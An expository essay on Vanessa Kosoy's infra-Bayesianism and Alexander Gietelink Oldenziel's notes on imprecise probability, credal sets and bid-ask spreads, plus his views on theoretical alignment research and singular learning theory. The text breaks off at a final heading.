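# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism

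## Who the two researchers are and what infra-Bayesianism says

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot hold a complete description of their world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing it in 2020. A standard Bayesian learner spreads probability over a list of hypotheses and shifts it as evidence comes in. Infra-Bayesianism lets each hypothesis leave some questions open and ranks plans by how badly they could turn out on those questions. The theory grew out of AI alignment, the field that tries to ensure that AI systems do what people want.

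Kosoy spent more than fifteen years in software engineering and took up alignment research around 2016, according to AXRP, an alignment research podcast that interviewed her in 2021. She and Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for funding to hire a third researcher, Kosoy says the group aims to build a mathematical theory of agents through what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda.

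Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a mathematically minded alignment researcher who also does much organising. He has posted announcements on the forum LessWrong for Timaeus, an organisation that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training, and ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment. An author database lists two papers under his name, including one on how transformers (the networks behind today's language models) represent beliefs internally. He knows Kosoy's programme first-hand. She thanks him and six others for reviewing the draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her long overview of the programme.

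### The problem of a world too big for its model

The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy compares its use to that of theory in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure reduces the question of whether it is safe to whether the proof's assumptions hold, though a user can still choose a birthday as the password. She wants alignment researchers to be able to prove, in the same way, that a given AI design pursues its user's goals within a stated model.

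Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. She lists several faults in it, including that nobody could run it. It can only value its own observations, so its goal can't be about, say, the number of people with malaria. And although it does well on average over the environments it considers, nothing guarantees that it does well in any particular one. Infra-Bayesianism addresses part of that last fault. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a complaint that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole programme.

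Learning theorists use the term realizability for the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Under this assumption, a Bayesian's predictions provably converge on what actually happens. Kosoy objects that no real agent meets the condition. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent itself and possibly other agents just as complex. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Even AIXI has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI.

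A learner can end up ignoring a perfect regularity because the hypothesis that contains it is badly wrong about something else. Suppose the world emits a sequence of bits in which every even position is 0 and the odd positions are an irregular mix, about half zeros and half ones. The learner has two hypotheses. The first predicts 0 in every even position with certainty and 1 in each odd position with probability 0.99. The second treats every bit as a fair coin flip. For four typical bits, with zeros in the two even positions and one 0 and one 1 in the odd positions, the first hypothesis gives a probability of about 0.01 and the second gives 1/16, or about 0.06. The gap grows with more bits, so the learner comes to believe the second hypothesis, which misses the pattern in the even positions.

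One possible fix is to add a third hypothesis, with zeros in the even places and fair coin flips in the odd ones. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy about a more general version of this: why not average over all the possibilities for the unknown bits? She answered that an average is still a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about bits that the learner knows nothing about. A learner that believes the odd bits are fair flips will accept any bet on them at slightly better than even odds, so if something in the environment sets those bits in response to its bets, it can lose every time.

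Kosoy's alternative is a hypothesis that predicts only the even bits. It remains true even if the odd bits are random, adversarial or uncomputable. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa (the names Appel and Kosoy used on the original posts) state the general aim: a learner that cannot learn its environment may still be able to learn and exploit some property of it.

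### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Formally, the hypothesis about even bits is the set of all probability distributions over sequences that give probability 1 to zeros in the even positions. Such a set is called a credal set. The term is Isaac Levi's and belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which philosophers, statisticians and economists had developed long before infra-Bayesianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. In Kosoy's usage the set must be closed, meaning it includes its limit points, and convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

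The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the committee. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. Without such probabilities the agent can't compute an ordinary expected payoff, so it computes the lowest one that the set allows. For a payoff f and a credal set P, the lower expectation is

E_P[f] = min over p in P of E_p[f],

where E_p[f] is the ordinary expectation of f under the single distribution p. The maximin rule tells the agent to choose the policy (a complete plan, with an action for every possible history) whose utility has the highest lower expectation. In the bit world, a bet that pays 1 if bit 2 is 0 has lower expectation 1. The same bet on bit 3 has lower expectation 0, and so does the opposite bet on bit 3. Offered a choice between either of the latter and a sure 0.1, the agent takes the 0.1.

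The agent can hold many credal sets at once, with an ordinary prior over them. It values a policy by the prior-weighted average of the lower expectations, so it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. This avoids the crippling pessimism that would result if the agent had to fear everything it couldn't exclude. Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for the imaginary adversary who picks the worst member of each set. If no one is working against the agent, it will do better than it planned for.

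### An urn that breaks the obvious update rule

So far this is standard imprecise probability. The difficulty comes when the agent learns something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual procedure is to update every distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule and then use the resulting set.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why this fails. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has probability 1/3, black has some probability θ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − θ. Someone draws a ball and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the guess is right.

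Beforehand, planning to bet on black amounts to holding a ticket that wins on black or yellow, with an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever θ is. Planning to bet on red amounts to holding a ticket that wins on red or yellow. Its expected payoff is 1 − θ, which could be as low as 1/3, so the maximin rule selects black.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. Updating each distribution separately gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + θ), which ranges from 1 down to 1/3. Black gets the remainder, which ranges from 0 up to 2/3. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent now bets on red. This reverses the plan it had made for this news, so economists would call its choices dynamically inconsistent.

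The reversal doesn't require total ignorance about the black balls. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, get it from an urn where the probability of the disputed colour lies between 1/4 and 5/12. They attribute it to the agent ignoring what a yellow ball would have paid. If the game is changed so that yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, against 0 for black. After the news "not yellow", an agent that has discarded the yellow branch can't tell the two games apart, so it must bet the same way in both, even though the best plans differ.

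People mostly ignore the branch that can no longer happen. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) ran a version of the game with 90 people, nearly all of them students, and set aside six who were indifferent between their options. Of the 46 who avoided unknown odds, 35 judged the later bets only by what could still happen, which contradicted their earlier choices. Six kept to their earlier choices, which meant letting an impossible outcome influence them, and five did neither. Nobody with that aversion could have satisfied both principles. The experiment is decent evidence about how people update, but it doesn't settle which principle a designer should give up when building an agent. Kosoy and Appel give up judging bets only by what can still happen, the principle that most of the 46 kept.

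### Infradistributions

The agent can keep to its plan if it remembers the payoff it expected from yellow. After the news, it keeps two things for each value of θ. The first is the old distribution with yellow removed and nothing rescaled, so red has weight 1/3 and black has weight θ. The second is a constant, 2/3 − θ, which is the expected payoff from yellow. To value a bet, the agent takes its expectation under the reduced distribution, adds the constant, and finds the minimum over θ. Black comes to θ + (2/3 − θ), which is 2/3 for every θ. Red comes to 1/3 + (2/3 − θ), which can fall to 1/3, so the agent still prefers black, as it planned.

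| Bet if not yellow | Payoff on yellow | Guaranteed value beforehand | After separate updating | With yellow's payoff counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yellow's payoff can also be some value c in between. Betting on red then still has a guaranteed value of 1/3, while betting on black has a guaranteed value of 2c/3, so the agent should bet on black whenever c exceeds 1/2.

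An infradistribution is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a constant of at least zero. The measure is a probability distribution multiplied by a non-negative scale factor. The value of a payoff f is the minimum of m(f) + b over the set, where m(f) is the expectation of f under the scaled distribution. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the scale factor represents how probable it was beforehand that the agent would land in this branch, and the constant represents the expected utility in the branches where it didn't. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every scale factor is 1 and every constant is 0.

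The definition also requires the set to be closed and convex, and to include every additional element that could never be the worst case. This makes any two sets that lead to the same choices count as the same object. For technical reasons, the additional elements include some measures with negative parts, which never affect a minimum. A payoff of 0 everywhere must have value 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere must have value 1. After an update, the agent restores these two values by subtracting a constant and rescaling, which doesn't change its preferences. The rescaling fails only if nothing the agent does makes any difference in the worst case, which corresponds to an ordinary Bayesian trying to update on an event of probability zero.

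Kosoy finds an equivalent description more elegant. A probability distribution maps payoffs linearly to expected values. An infradistribution also maps payoffs to values, but with two weaker properties in place of linearity: a larger payoff never gets a smaller value, and a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the corresponding mixture of their values. The second property, concavity, makes hedging attractive.

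In the urn example, the scale factor and the constant change together. Appel and Kosoy give another example where only the constant matters. A fair coin lands, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 1/2 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, and it plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails.

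When the coin lands heads, updating each environment separately leaves the agent indifferent, because both environments gave heads the same probability and each word earns 0 in one of them. But the tails branch was worth 1/2 to the agent in the first environment and 1/4 in the second. With those constants added, saying "heads" has a total value of 1 in the first environment and 1/4 in the second, while saying "tails" has 1/2 and 3/4. The worst case is 1/4 for "heads" and 1/2 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails". If it had planned to say "heads" after tails, the constants would have been 0 and 1/4, and it should have said "heads" here.

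### What was already known

The update rule is older than infra-Bayesianism; Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published it in 1993. Pires summarises it clearly in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002). To compare two options after an event has happened, the agent fixes some payoff h for the case where it didn't happen, attaches h to both options, and compares the results using its original preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize. With that choice, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability, and updates those.

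In the urn game where yellow pays 1, this gives the right answer. The agent behaves as if the urn had no yellow balls, with red at 1/3 and black at 2/3. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, reaches the same posterior by a related rule and gives the intuition that hearing the ball is not of one disputed colour suggests the urn holds more of the other. Where yellow pays nothing, though, the best-prize rule recommends black even though the agent had planned to choose red. This is why Hanany and Klibanoff count Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that lead to reversals. Kosoy describes an equivalent rule as dynamically consistent, which is compatible with their verdict because infra-Bayesianism sets h to whatever the agent's plan would have paid, and this prevents the reversal.

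*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the rule as equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, but in different mathematical language. Kosoy says the main novelty is combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards.

This combination yields a treatment of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box, which holds $1,000. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the prediction unspecified and assign an infinite reward to any history in which the prediction proves false. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as though the predictor will be right and takes one box. Kosoy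 acknowledged on AXRP that this method fails in a version with transparent boxes, where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may have no chance of arising.

### Regret and learnability

Reinforcement learning theory also supplies a standard of success. For an agent that acts, a hypothesis has to cover the effects of its behaviour, so it takes the form of a law Λ that assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over possible histories. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Appel and Kosoy now recommend over their own first posts, builds the theory up from these laws. Write V(π, Λ) for the lower expectation of utility when the agent follows π and the law is Λ. The regret of π under Λ is

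Reg(π, Λ) = max over π′ of V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ),

the gap between the best guarantee available to someone who knew Λ from the start and the guarantee that π provides.

A collection of laws is learnable if some family of policies has regret that goes to zero under every law in the collection as the agent becomes more patient, meaning that it gives more weight to the distant future. The agent makes mistakes early on while it learns, but with enough patience their effect on regret is negligible. As in the classical case, if a countable collection is learnable and the agent's prior gives every law in it positive weight, then the policy that is optimal under that prior learns the collection.

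Infra-Bayesianism still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which the true environment has to lie inside a hypothesis but doesn't have to be one itself. If it lies inside Λ, the agent's real expected utility is at least V(π, Λ), which is close to the best guarantee Λ permits once the regret is small. In the bit world, an agent that bets repeatedly on even bits will end up winning nearly all of those bets, whatever generates the odd ones.

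An agent with low regret under a vague law may still get far less reward than an agent that knew the whole truth, because a vague law guarantees little. Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are a separate obstacle to low regret. Suppose an agent's first action is A or B. In one possible environment, A leads to permanent reward and B to permanent loss, and in the other it is the reverse. No policy can have low regret in both, because the agent can find out which environment it is in only by making the irreversible choice.

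## How Gietelink Oldenziel explains the mathematics

Gietelink Oldenziel explained credal sets in two short notes on LessWrong, posted under his earlier account name, "Self-Embedded Agent". He wrote them on or shortly before 16 September 2022, while taking part in Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment research. The LessWrong page on Refine gives that date for *Refine Blogpost Day #3: The shortforms I did write*, the post in which he introduces the notes. He may have written them a few days earlier, because some participants spread their writing over the whole week (adamShimi 2022, *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*). The notes are quick sketches, but in his profile, *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel*, he refers readers to notes of this kind for most of his writing.

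### Probabilities as prices

The first note, *Imprecise Probability I*, starts from a credal set P and takes two numbers from it for each event A:

upper(A) = max over p in P of p(A), and lower(A) = min over p in P of p(A).

He reads these as prices. If a ticket pays 1 when A happens, an agent that follows the maximin rule will buy it at any price up to the lower probability, because every distribution in the set then gives an expected profit of zero or more. For the same reason, it will sell at any price at or above the upper probability. If a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent buys a ticket on heads at 0.3 or less, sells at 0.7 or more, and otherwise doesn't trade. Traders call the gap between the two prices the bid-ask spread.

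If the agent knows a coin is fair, both prices are 0.5 and the spread is zero, even though nobody can predict the toss. Gietelink Oldenziel therefore connects the spread with the difference between aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the world) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge).

His main claim is that the spread measures how adversarial a situation is. Suppose the agent quotes a single price of 0.5 for the unknown coin, and the other trader knows the bias. If the bias is 0.7, the trader buys and expects to gain 0.2 per ticket. If it is 0.3, the trader sells and expects the same gain. The agent prevents both losses by offering to buy at 0.3 and sell at 0.7.

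His first example comes from the stock market. When a company holds an earnings call to tell investors about its results, the spread on its shares widens. He says this is because dealers expect private information to arrive and protect themselves against "being mugged". If the news will make a share worth either 90 or 110, a dealer who keeps quoting 100 loses 10 a share to anyone who already knows which.

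It is a little too strong, though, to say that the spread of a credal set "measures adversariality", because the spread depends only on the set and not on who the opponent is. It shows how exposed the agent would be to a better-informed opponent, but not whether there is one. The spread also has a drawback, since the agent with the unknown coin turns down heads at 0.45 even when the seller knows nothing about the coin either.

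His second example is a bet that may never be settled. In a prediction market, a ticket on A pays if the organisers rule that A happened, and a ticket on not-A pays if they rule that it didn't. If they never rule, neither ticket pays. He points out that someone who expects no ruling should therefore sell tickets on A, whatever they think about A itself. Suppose the organisers have a 50% chance of ruling for A, a 30% chance of ruling against it and a 20% chance of never ruling. A ticket on A is then worth 0.5 and a ticket on not-A is worth 0.3. The probability of A itself could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how often A is true in the cases without a ruling. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the chance of no ruling, as he says it should. But the range comes from one ordinary probability distribution over three possible outcomes, so the agent doesn't need Knightian uncertainty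 about the ruling to get it.

In the third example, an adversary reveals A if it happened and makes sure the question is never settled if it didn't. Gietelink Oldenziel considers this kind of selective reporting essential in politics. He advises buying A and selling not-A. Selling not-A is right because those tickets will never pay. Buying A is right only if the price is below A's probability, perhaps because other traders have marked it down for the risk of no ruling. Gietelink Oldenziel doesn't specify what happens to bets when there is no ruling. If the market cancels them, both halves of his advice work, because a buyer of A either wins or gets a refund, but the seller in the second example gains nothing by foreseeing that no ruling will come.

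He remarks in passing that adversarial situations are part of why Kosoy is interested in imprecise probability. That is fair, since the learner that keeps losing its bets on the odd bits makes the same mistake as the agent that quotes 0.5 for the unknown coin. But her interest extends beyond adversarial situations. She told AXRP that the failure of realizability is closely related to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can lack a true hypothesis even without an opponent.

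### A puzzle about forecasts

Gietelink Oldenziel ends the first note with an oddity in how people forecast, quoting someone who had asked people about future events in two ways. One version asks how many years until an event has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other asks for its probability within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first version produces earlier dates. The person he quotes had tried this only with questions about AI.

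He writes that a credal set could explain this, though people usually treat it as a failure of rationality. In his view, the first version asks for a worst case, meaning that at least one distribution in the set reaches 50% by the date given. The second asks what every distribution in the set supports, so the answer is the minimum.

To test the idea on a simple case, suppose an event has a constant yearly rate h, and the forecaster knows only that h is between 1% and 4%. The chance that the event has happened by year t is then 1 − e^(−ht).

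| Yearly rate | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 69 | about 18% |
| 4% | about 17 | about 55% |

A forecaster who answers both questions from the same row is consistent. The oddity appears only if the forecaster answers the question about dates from the 4% row and the question about the next 20 years from the 1% row. The answers are then "50% within 17 years" and "18% within 20 years", which cannot both hold for a single distribution. Swapping the rows gives "50% within 69 years" and "55% within 20 years", the opposite of what the survey found.

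His account therefore fits the observed answers by using the upper probability for the first version and the lower for the second. But having a credal set doesn't by itself make people do this. An agent deciding how much to pay for a bet on the event would use the lower probability for both versions and answer 69 years and 18%. People could produce the observed pattern by habitually giving the smallest number in the range, whether the question asks for years or a percentage, but he gives no reason to think they have this habit.

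The passage he quotes also reports a second effect that his account doesn't cover. People give a different date for a 10% chance when the question stands alone than when it appears next to questions about 50% and 90%. A credal set gives the same range of dates for 10% in both cases. If people are that sensitive to the layout of a questionnaire, this might explain the first effect too. One way to check would be to ask about events whose rate people know, since the gap should then disappear if his account is right.

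He warns that this doesn't prove the idea is the real reason for the effect, and calls it "just a possible explanation".

### Definitions that come apart

In the second note, *Concept splintering in Imprecise Probability*, Gietelink Oldenziel describes how generalising a mathematical theory often causes two previously equivalent definitions to pick out different things. He calls this concept splintering and gives two examples from the generalisation of single distributions to credal sets.

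Symmetry is the easier case. For the coin with a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" turns a bias of 0.3 into 0.7 and a bias of 0.6 into 0.4. The set of biases stays the same, but 0.5 is the only member that does not change. He calls symmetry of the whole set epistemic invariance and symmetry of every member aleatoric invariance. The two are the same when the set has only one member, so the difference doesn't show up in ordinary probability theory.

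He uses the distinction to clarify an old dispute about how to choose a prior. One side, which he calls ultra-Jaynesian after the physicist E. T. Jaynes, holds that someone who knows nothing that distinguishes heads from tails must give each a probability of 1/2. The other side replies that this requires evidence that the coin is symmetric. A credal set is compatible with both intuitions. Someone who knows nothing about the coin can hold the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, which treats heads and tails alike, and narrow it to 0.5 after examining the coin. Someone who has found the coin to be fair would pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, or for the same ticket on tails, while someone who knows nothing about the coin would buy neither.

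The other case is independence. In ordinary probability theory, and leaving aside events of probability zero, three conditions on x and y are equivalent:

1. The probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities.
2. Learning y leaves the probabilities for x unchanged.
3. Learning x leaves the probabilities for y unchanged.

He says that for credal sets, the first becomes "strong" or aleatoric independence, and the other two become different kinds of irrelevance, of y to x and of x to y.

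The note has no worked example, but it is easy to construct one in which irrelevance runs in only one direction. Someone tosses a fair coin, then tosses a second coin, taken from box 1 if the first landed heads and from box 2 if it landed tails. Each box holds a coin with an unknown bias between 0.3 and 0.7. The first toss is irrelevant to the second, because the second coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 whichever box it came from. The second toss is relevant to the first, as the calculation shows when someone hears only that the second landed heads. If the coin in box 1 has bias 0.7 and the one in box 2 has bias 0.3, the probability that the first toss landed heads is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15), or 0.7. If the biases are reversed, it is 0.3. Hearing the second result therefore changes the probability of heads on the first toss from exactly 0.5 to anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

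Strong independence also needs more care than he gives it. Two independent tosses both land heads with probability 0.09 if the bias is 0.3, and 0.49 if it is 0.7. A convex set that contains both of these distributions must also contain their equal mixture, in which each toss has a 0.5 chance of heads but both land heads with probability 0.29, not the 0.25 that independence would require. The first condition therefore can't hold for every member of such a set. Theorists instead require it only of the extreme points, the members that aren't mixtures of others.

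A reader replied that mutual information, which measures how much two variables reveal about each other, splinters in the same way when there are more than two variables. For two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match, three formulas that agree in the two-variable case give −1, 1 and 2 bits. Gietelink Oldenziel called this "a fantastic example" and said it might push him to finish a long post on concept splintering.

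### Where the notes stop short of infra-Bayesianism

Nearly all of this is standard imprecise probability. *An Ambiguous State Machine* (2025), a work on blockchain mechanisms, traces the use of lower and upper probabilities to Smith in 1961. Quaeghebeur's *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026) covers probability intervals and credal sets in one day of a summer school. The market examples and the forecasting idea are Gietelink Oldenziel's own applications of the theory.

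A credal set is the simplest kind of infra-Bayesian hypothesis, so what he says about spreads and symmetry also applies to infra-Bayesianism. What he says about irrelevance doesn't carry over so easily, because the two-coin example relies on updating each distribution separately, which is the procedure that made the agent with Ellsberg's urn abandon its plan. He doesn't discuss policies, regret or that urn problem in either note. In the first note, he says that Kosoy's infradistributions generalise imprecise probability "in a way that I do not fully understand yet".

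His own language of prices can express part of what was missing. Suppose an agent has just heard some news and has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. The first made the news three times as likely as the second did. Outcome 0 is now certain in the first environment, and outcome 1 is certain in the second. If the agent would have earned nothing had the news not come, its rescaled infradistribution values a choice at the smaller of its payoff on outcome 1 and three times its payoff on outcome 0. The agent has 50 cents and can stake any part of it on outcome 1 at even odds. Staking nothing has a value of 0.50, and staking everything has a value of 0. Staking 25 cents is best, with a value of 0.75.

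With a credal set, a partial stake in such a bet is never better than both extremes, because the value changes linearly with the stake. One buying price and one selling price are therefore enough to describe the agent. With an infradistribution, the price the agent will accept can depend on how much it has already staked. Gietelink Oldenziel came close to this idea in another short note from the same period, where he argued that beliefs resemble a market's order book, in which the price varies with the quantity.

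### Exchanges with Kosoy

His most technical exchange with Kosoy is about Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (Johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives rules for deducing new diagrams from ones already known to fit a probability distribution. One rule is that a chain such as rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement can be redrawn with arrows from wet pavement to the other two, because the same distributions fit both diagrams.

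In a review from around December 2024, Kosoy asked whether rules like this follow from the axioms of some type of category. A category consists of objects and arrows between them that can be chained together, and a functor is a map from one category to another that preserves the chaining. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that, from what he had heard, a Bayes net is a functor from a free Cartesian category to a category of probability spaces. Roughly, the diagram has empty boxes and wires, and the functor assigns a set of possible values to each wire and a table of conditional probabilities to each box.

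Kosoy thought this seemed right but asked again whether anyone could derive the rules. Gietelink Oldenziel had said what a Bayes net is, but she wanted to know which nets follow from which. He wrote nothing more in the thread. Months later a commenter, Lorxus, who had spent a summer on the problem, added that the definition needs a bit more than a free Cartesian category. One difficulty is that in a Cartesian category, copying the output of a process is the same as running the process twice. Copying the result of a coin toss always gives a matching pair, but two tosses may differ. The Markov categories that Kosoy mentioned in her answer drop this requirement.

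In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposed the name "metacosmology" for a hypothetical field that would study which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the minds in them would want and what resources they would have. The aim would be to infer who might be running a simulation of our world. She worried that a superintelligent AI could come under the influence of such simulators, and she considered giving it an "atheist prior" that rules them out. Gietelink Oldenziel replied only, "Why do bad things happen to good people?" This is presumably a joke about the idea's resemblance to theology, and it doesn't show what he thought of the proposal.

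He engages more seriously with Kosoy's ideas when he uses them in his own writing. In one short note he credits her with teaching him the concept of a trap, an irreversible mistake, and applies it to the difference between natural and artificial things. People have lived with natural substances for many generations and would know by now if those substances caused infertility, whereas a new chemical could cause it before anyone found out.

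In a comment collected in *All of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Comments + Replies*, Gietelink Oldenziel corrects another researcher about quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of always taking the best one. He says that quantilizers can be reflectively stable, meaning they wouldn't choose to turn themselves into a different kind of agent, and cites work by Kosoy's collaborator Alex Appel that was not yet public.

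## Where he places Kosoy's work in theoretical alignment

In November 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel published a written dialogue with fellow researchers Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott about the future of agent foundations. The three took the value of the field for granted and discussed how to strengthen it. He didn't mention Kosoy, so applying anything in the dialogue to her programme is inference.

### Pockets and bets

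He argues that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders find it hard to tell what such a group has achieved. It may have solved three parts of a problem but have no finished answer to show because it is stuck on the fourth. He also warns that many people who claim deep expertise are frauds or mistaken. He gives a "conservative estimate", without a source, that 90–95% of academic work in science and engineering is irrelevant or bad.

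Because these groups vary so much in value, he wants the alignment field to "think like a VC" (venture capitalist) and back a broad range of very specific bets. If 20 independent programmes each had a 5% chance of success, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would succeed, so someone who reasons this way can support a programme they expect to fail.

Kosoy's group looks like one of these pockets. It is tiny, it has worked for years on mathematics that few others follow, and its results are partial in the way he describes. By 2023 it had an update rule, a treatment of Newcomb's problem and an analysis of regret for a simple class of repeated choices, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still listed the extension to full reinforcement learning as open. A group on the wrong track could look the same from outside, though. His argument is a reason not to dismiss infra-Bayesianism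 for being hard to read, but it gives little evidence about whether the theory will work.

Kosoy's advice differs slightly from Gietelink Oldenziel's wish for more research programmes, because she wants more people working on hers. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had argued that adding people to an existing alignment programme doesn't help much. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes her reply that her programme has many problems people could work on in parallel. A large enough field could both expand her programme and start new ones, but at present these efforts would recruit from the same small pool of mathematicians.

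### Three tests for a researcher

Later in the dialogue he lists three things he looks for in a researcher. The first is real concern for alignment. He worries about people who drift into making AI more capable and people who use "alignment" as a label for whatever they already wanted to study.

The first worry hardly applies to Kosoy, who advises researchers to hold back results that could speed up AI development. The second is harder to judge. She argues that every fundamental question about intelligent agents matters for alignment, because an AI that lacks some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, and one that has an aspect nobody understands is probably misaligned. That argument could justify almost any research on agents. In the dialogue, Ammann raised a similar danger, that people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without connecting them to AI risk. Kosoy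 does make that connection by proposing a design for an AI that learns its user's values and acts on them, though she calls the design speculative.

His second test is a belief in theory. He says experiments matter but can't guarantee safety by themselves. Kosoy holds nearly the same view. She argues that without a theory, nobody can be confident that experimental results will carry over to new systems. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023), Petillo introduces her agenda as a case for more theoretical work.

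The third test is whether the researcher has "swallowed the bitter lesson". The phrase refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods using ever more computing power beat methods built on human insight. Gietelink Oldenziel uses it to rule out people who won't accept that large language models are here. He also complains about theorists who take no interest in how deep learning works in practice.

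Kosoy's work is a looser fit here. She starts from AIXI and gives the theory of deep learning low priority. But she considers it plausible that today's networks already learn in roughly the way she is trying to describe, and she leaves open whether the AI she hopes for would resemble them. Although she doesn't deny the bitter lesson, her programme makes little use of deep learning practice, so it would satisfy the narrow version of Oldenziel's test better than the broad one.

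### Two theories of learning

His one direct criticism that might affect Kosoy's programme concerns learning theory and appears in a comment on a proposal by Jeremy Gillen. Gillen suggested in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) that an AI should pursue a goal less forcefully when it has learned that goal less reliably. He measured reliability with a generalization bound, a guarantee about how badly a trained model can do on new examples from the same source as its training data. Such bounds can be loose. He cites one that limits an image classifier's error to about 16%, when its true error is about 1.8%.

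Gietelink Oldenziel replied that classical learning theory is flawed because it predicts that neural networks should overfit "when they don't". He called singular learning theory the correct way to understand this.

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data and then fails on new data. Classical theory measures how flexible a model is, for example by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. If that number is small compared with the amount of training data, a model that fits the data will probably do well on new examples. Large networks can fit even random labels, so their VC dimension is too high for this guarantee to apply, yet they often do well on new data. The guarantee predicts nothing where it doesn't apply, so his complaint better fits the rule of thumb that statisticians drew from the theory, which was to avoid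 models with far more parameters than data.

Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many parameter settings of a network give the same function. For example, suppose a model predicts y = abx, with adjustable parameters a and b, and the true y is always 0. The model is right whenever a or b is 0, so the correct settings form a cross. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of all settings have an error (ab)² below 0.0001. In an ordinary two-parameter model with the same range, one correct setting and error a² + b², about 0.008% of settings fall below that threshold.

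A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on all settings therefore has far more weight near the right answer in the first model. Watanabe summarises this in a number λ, the learning coefficient. For small ε, the share of settings with error below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2, which is 1 for two parameters, but the model with the cross has λ = 1/2. When the model can represent the truth, the learner's average excess error after n examples is about λ/n, measured by the log of the probability it gave to what happened. A network with millions of parameters can thus learn as fast as a much smaller model if λ is small. The redundancy is called degeneracy, and one heading in *Idle Thoughts*, on Gietelink Oldenziel's site, is "Simplicity = Degeneracy".

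Vinayak Pathak questioned on LessWrong whether this explains anything that VC dimension doesn't. VC dimension depends only on which functions a model can represent, so two settings that give the same function count once. He is right that redundancy alone doesn't break the classical theory. Singular learning theory is new in that it weights functions by the share of settings that produce them. A network may be able to represent a vast number of wild functions, but each can occupy a tiny share of its settings. However, the theory describes a Bayesian learner, while engineers train networks by adjusting one setting step by step. Calling it *the* correct account therefore claims more than the theory has established.

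### Whether the criticism reaches Kosoy

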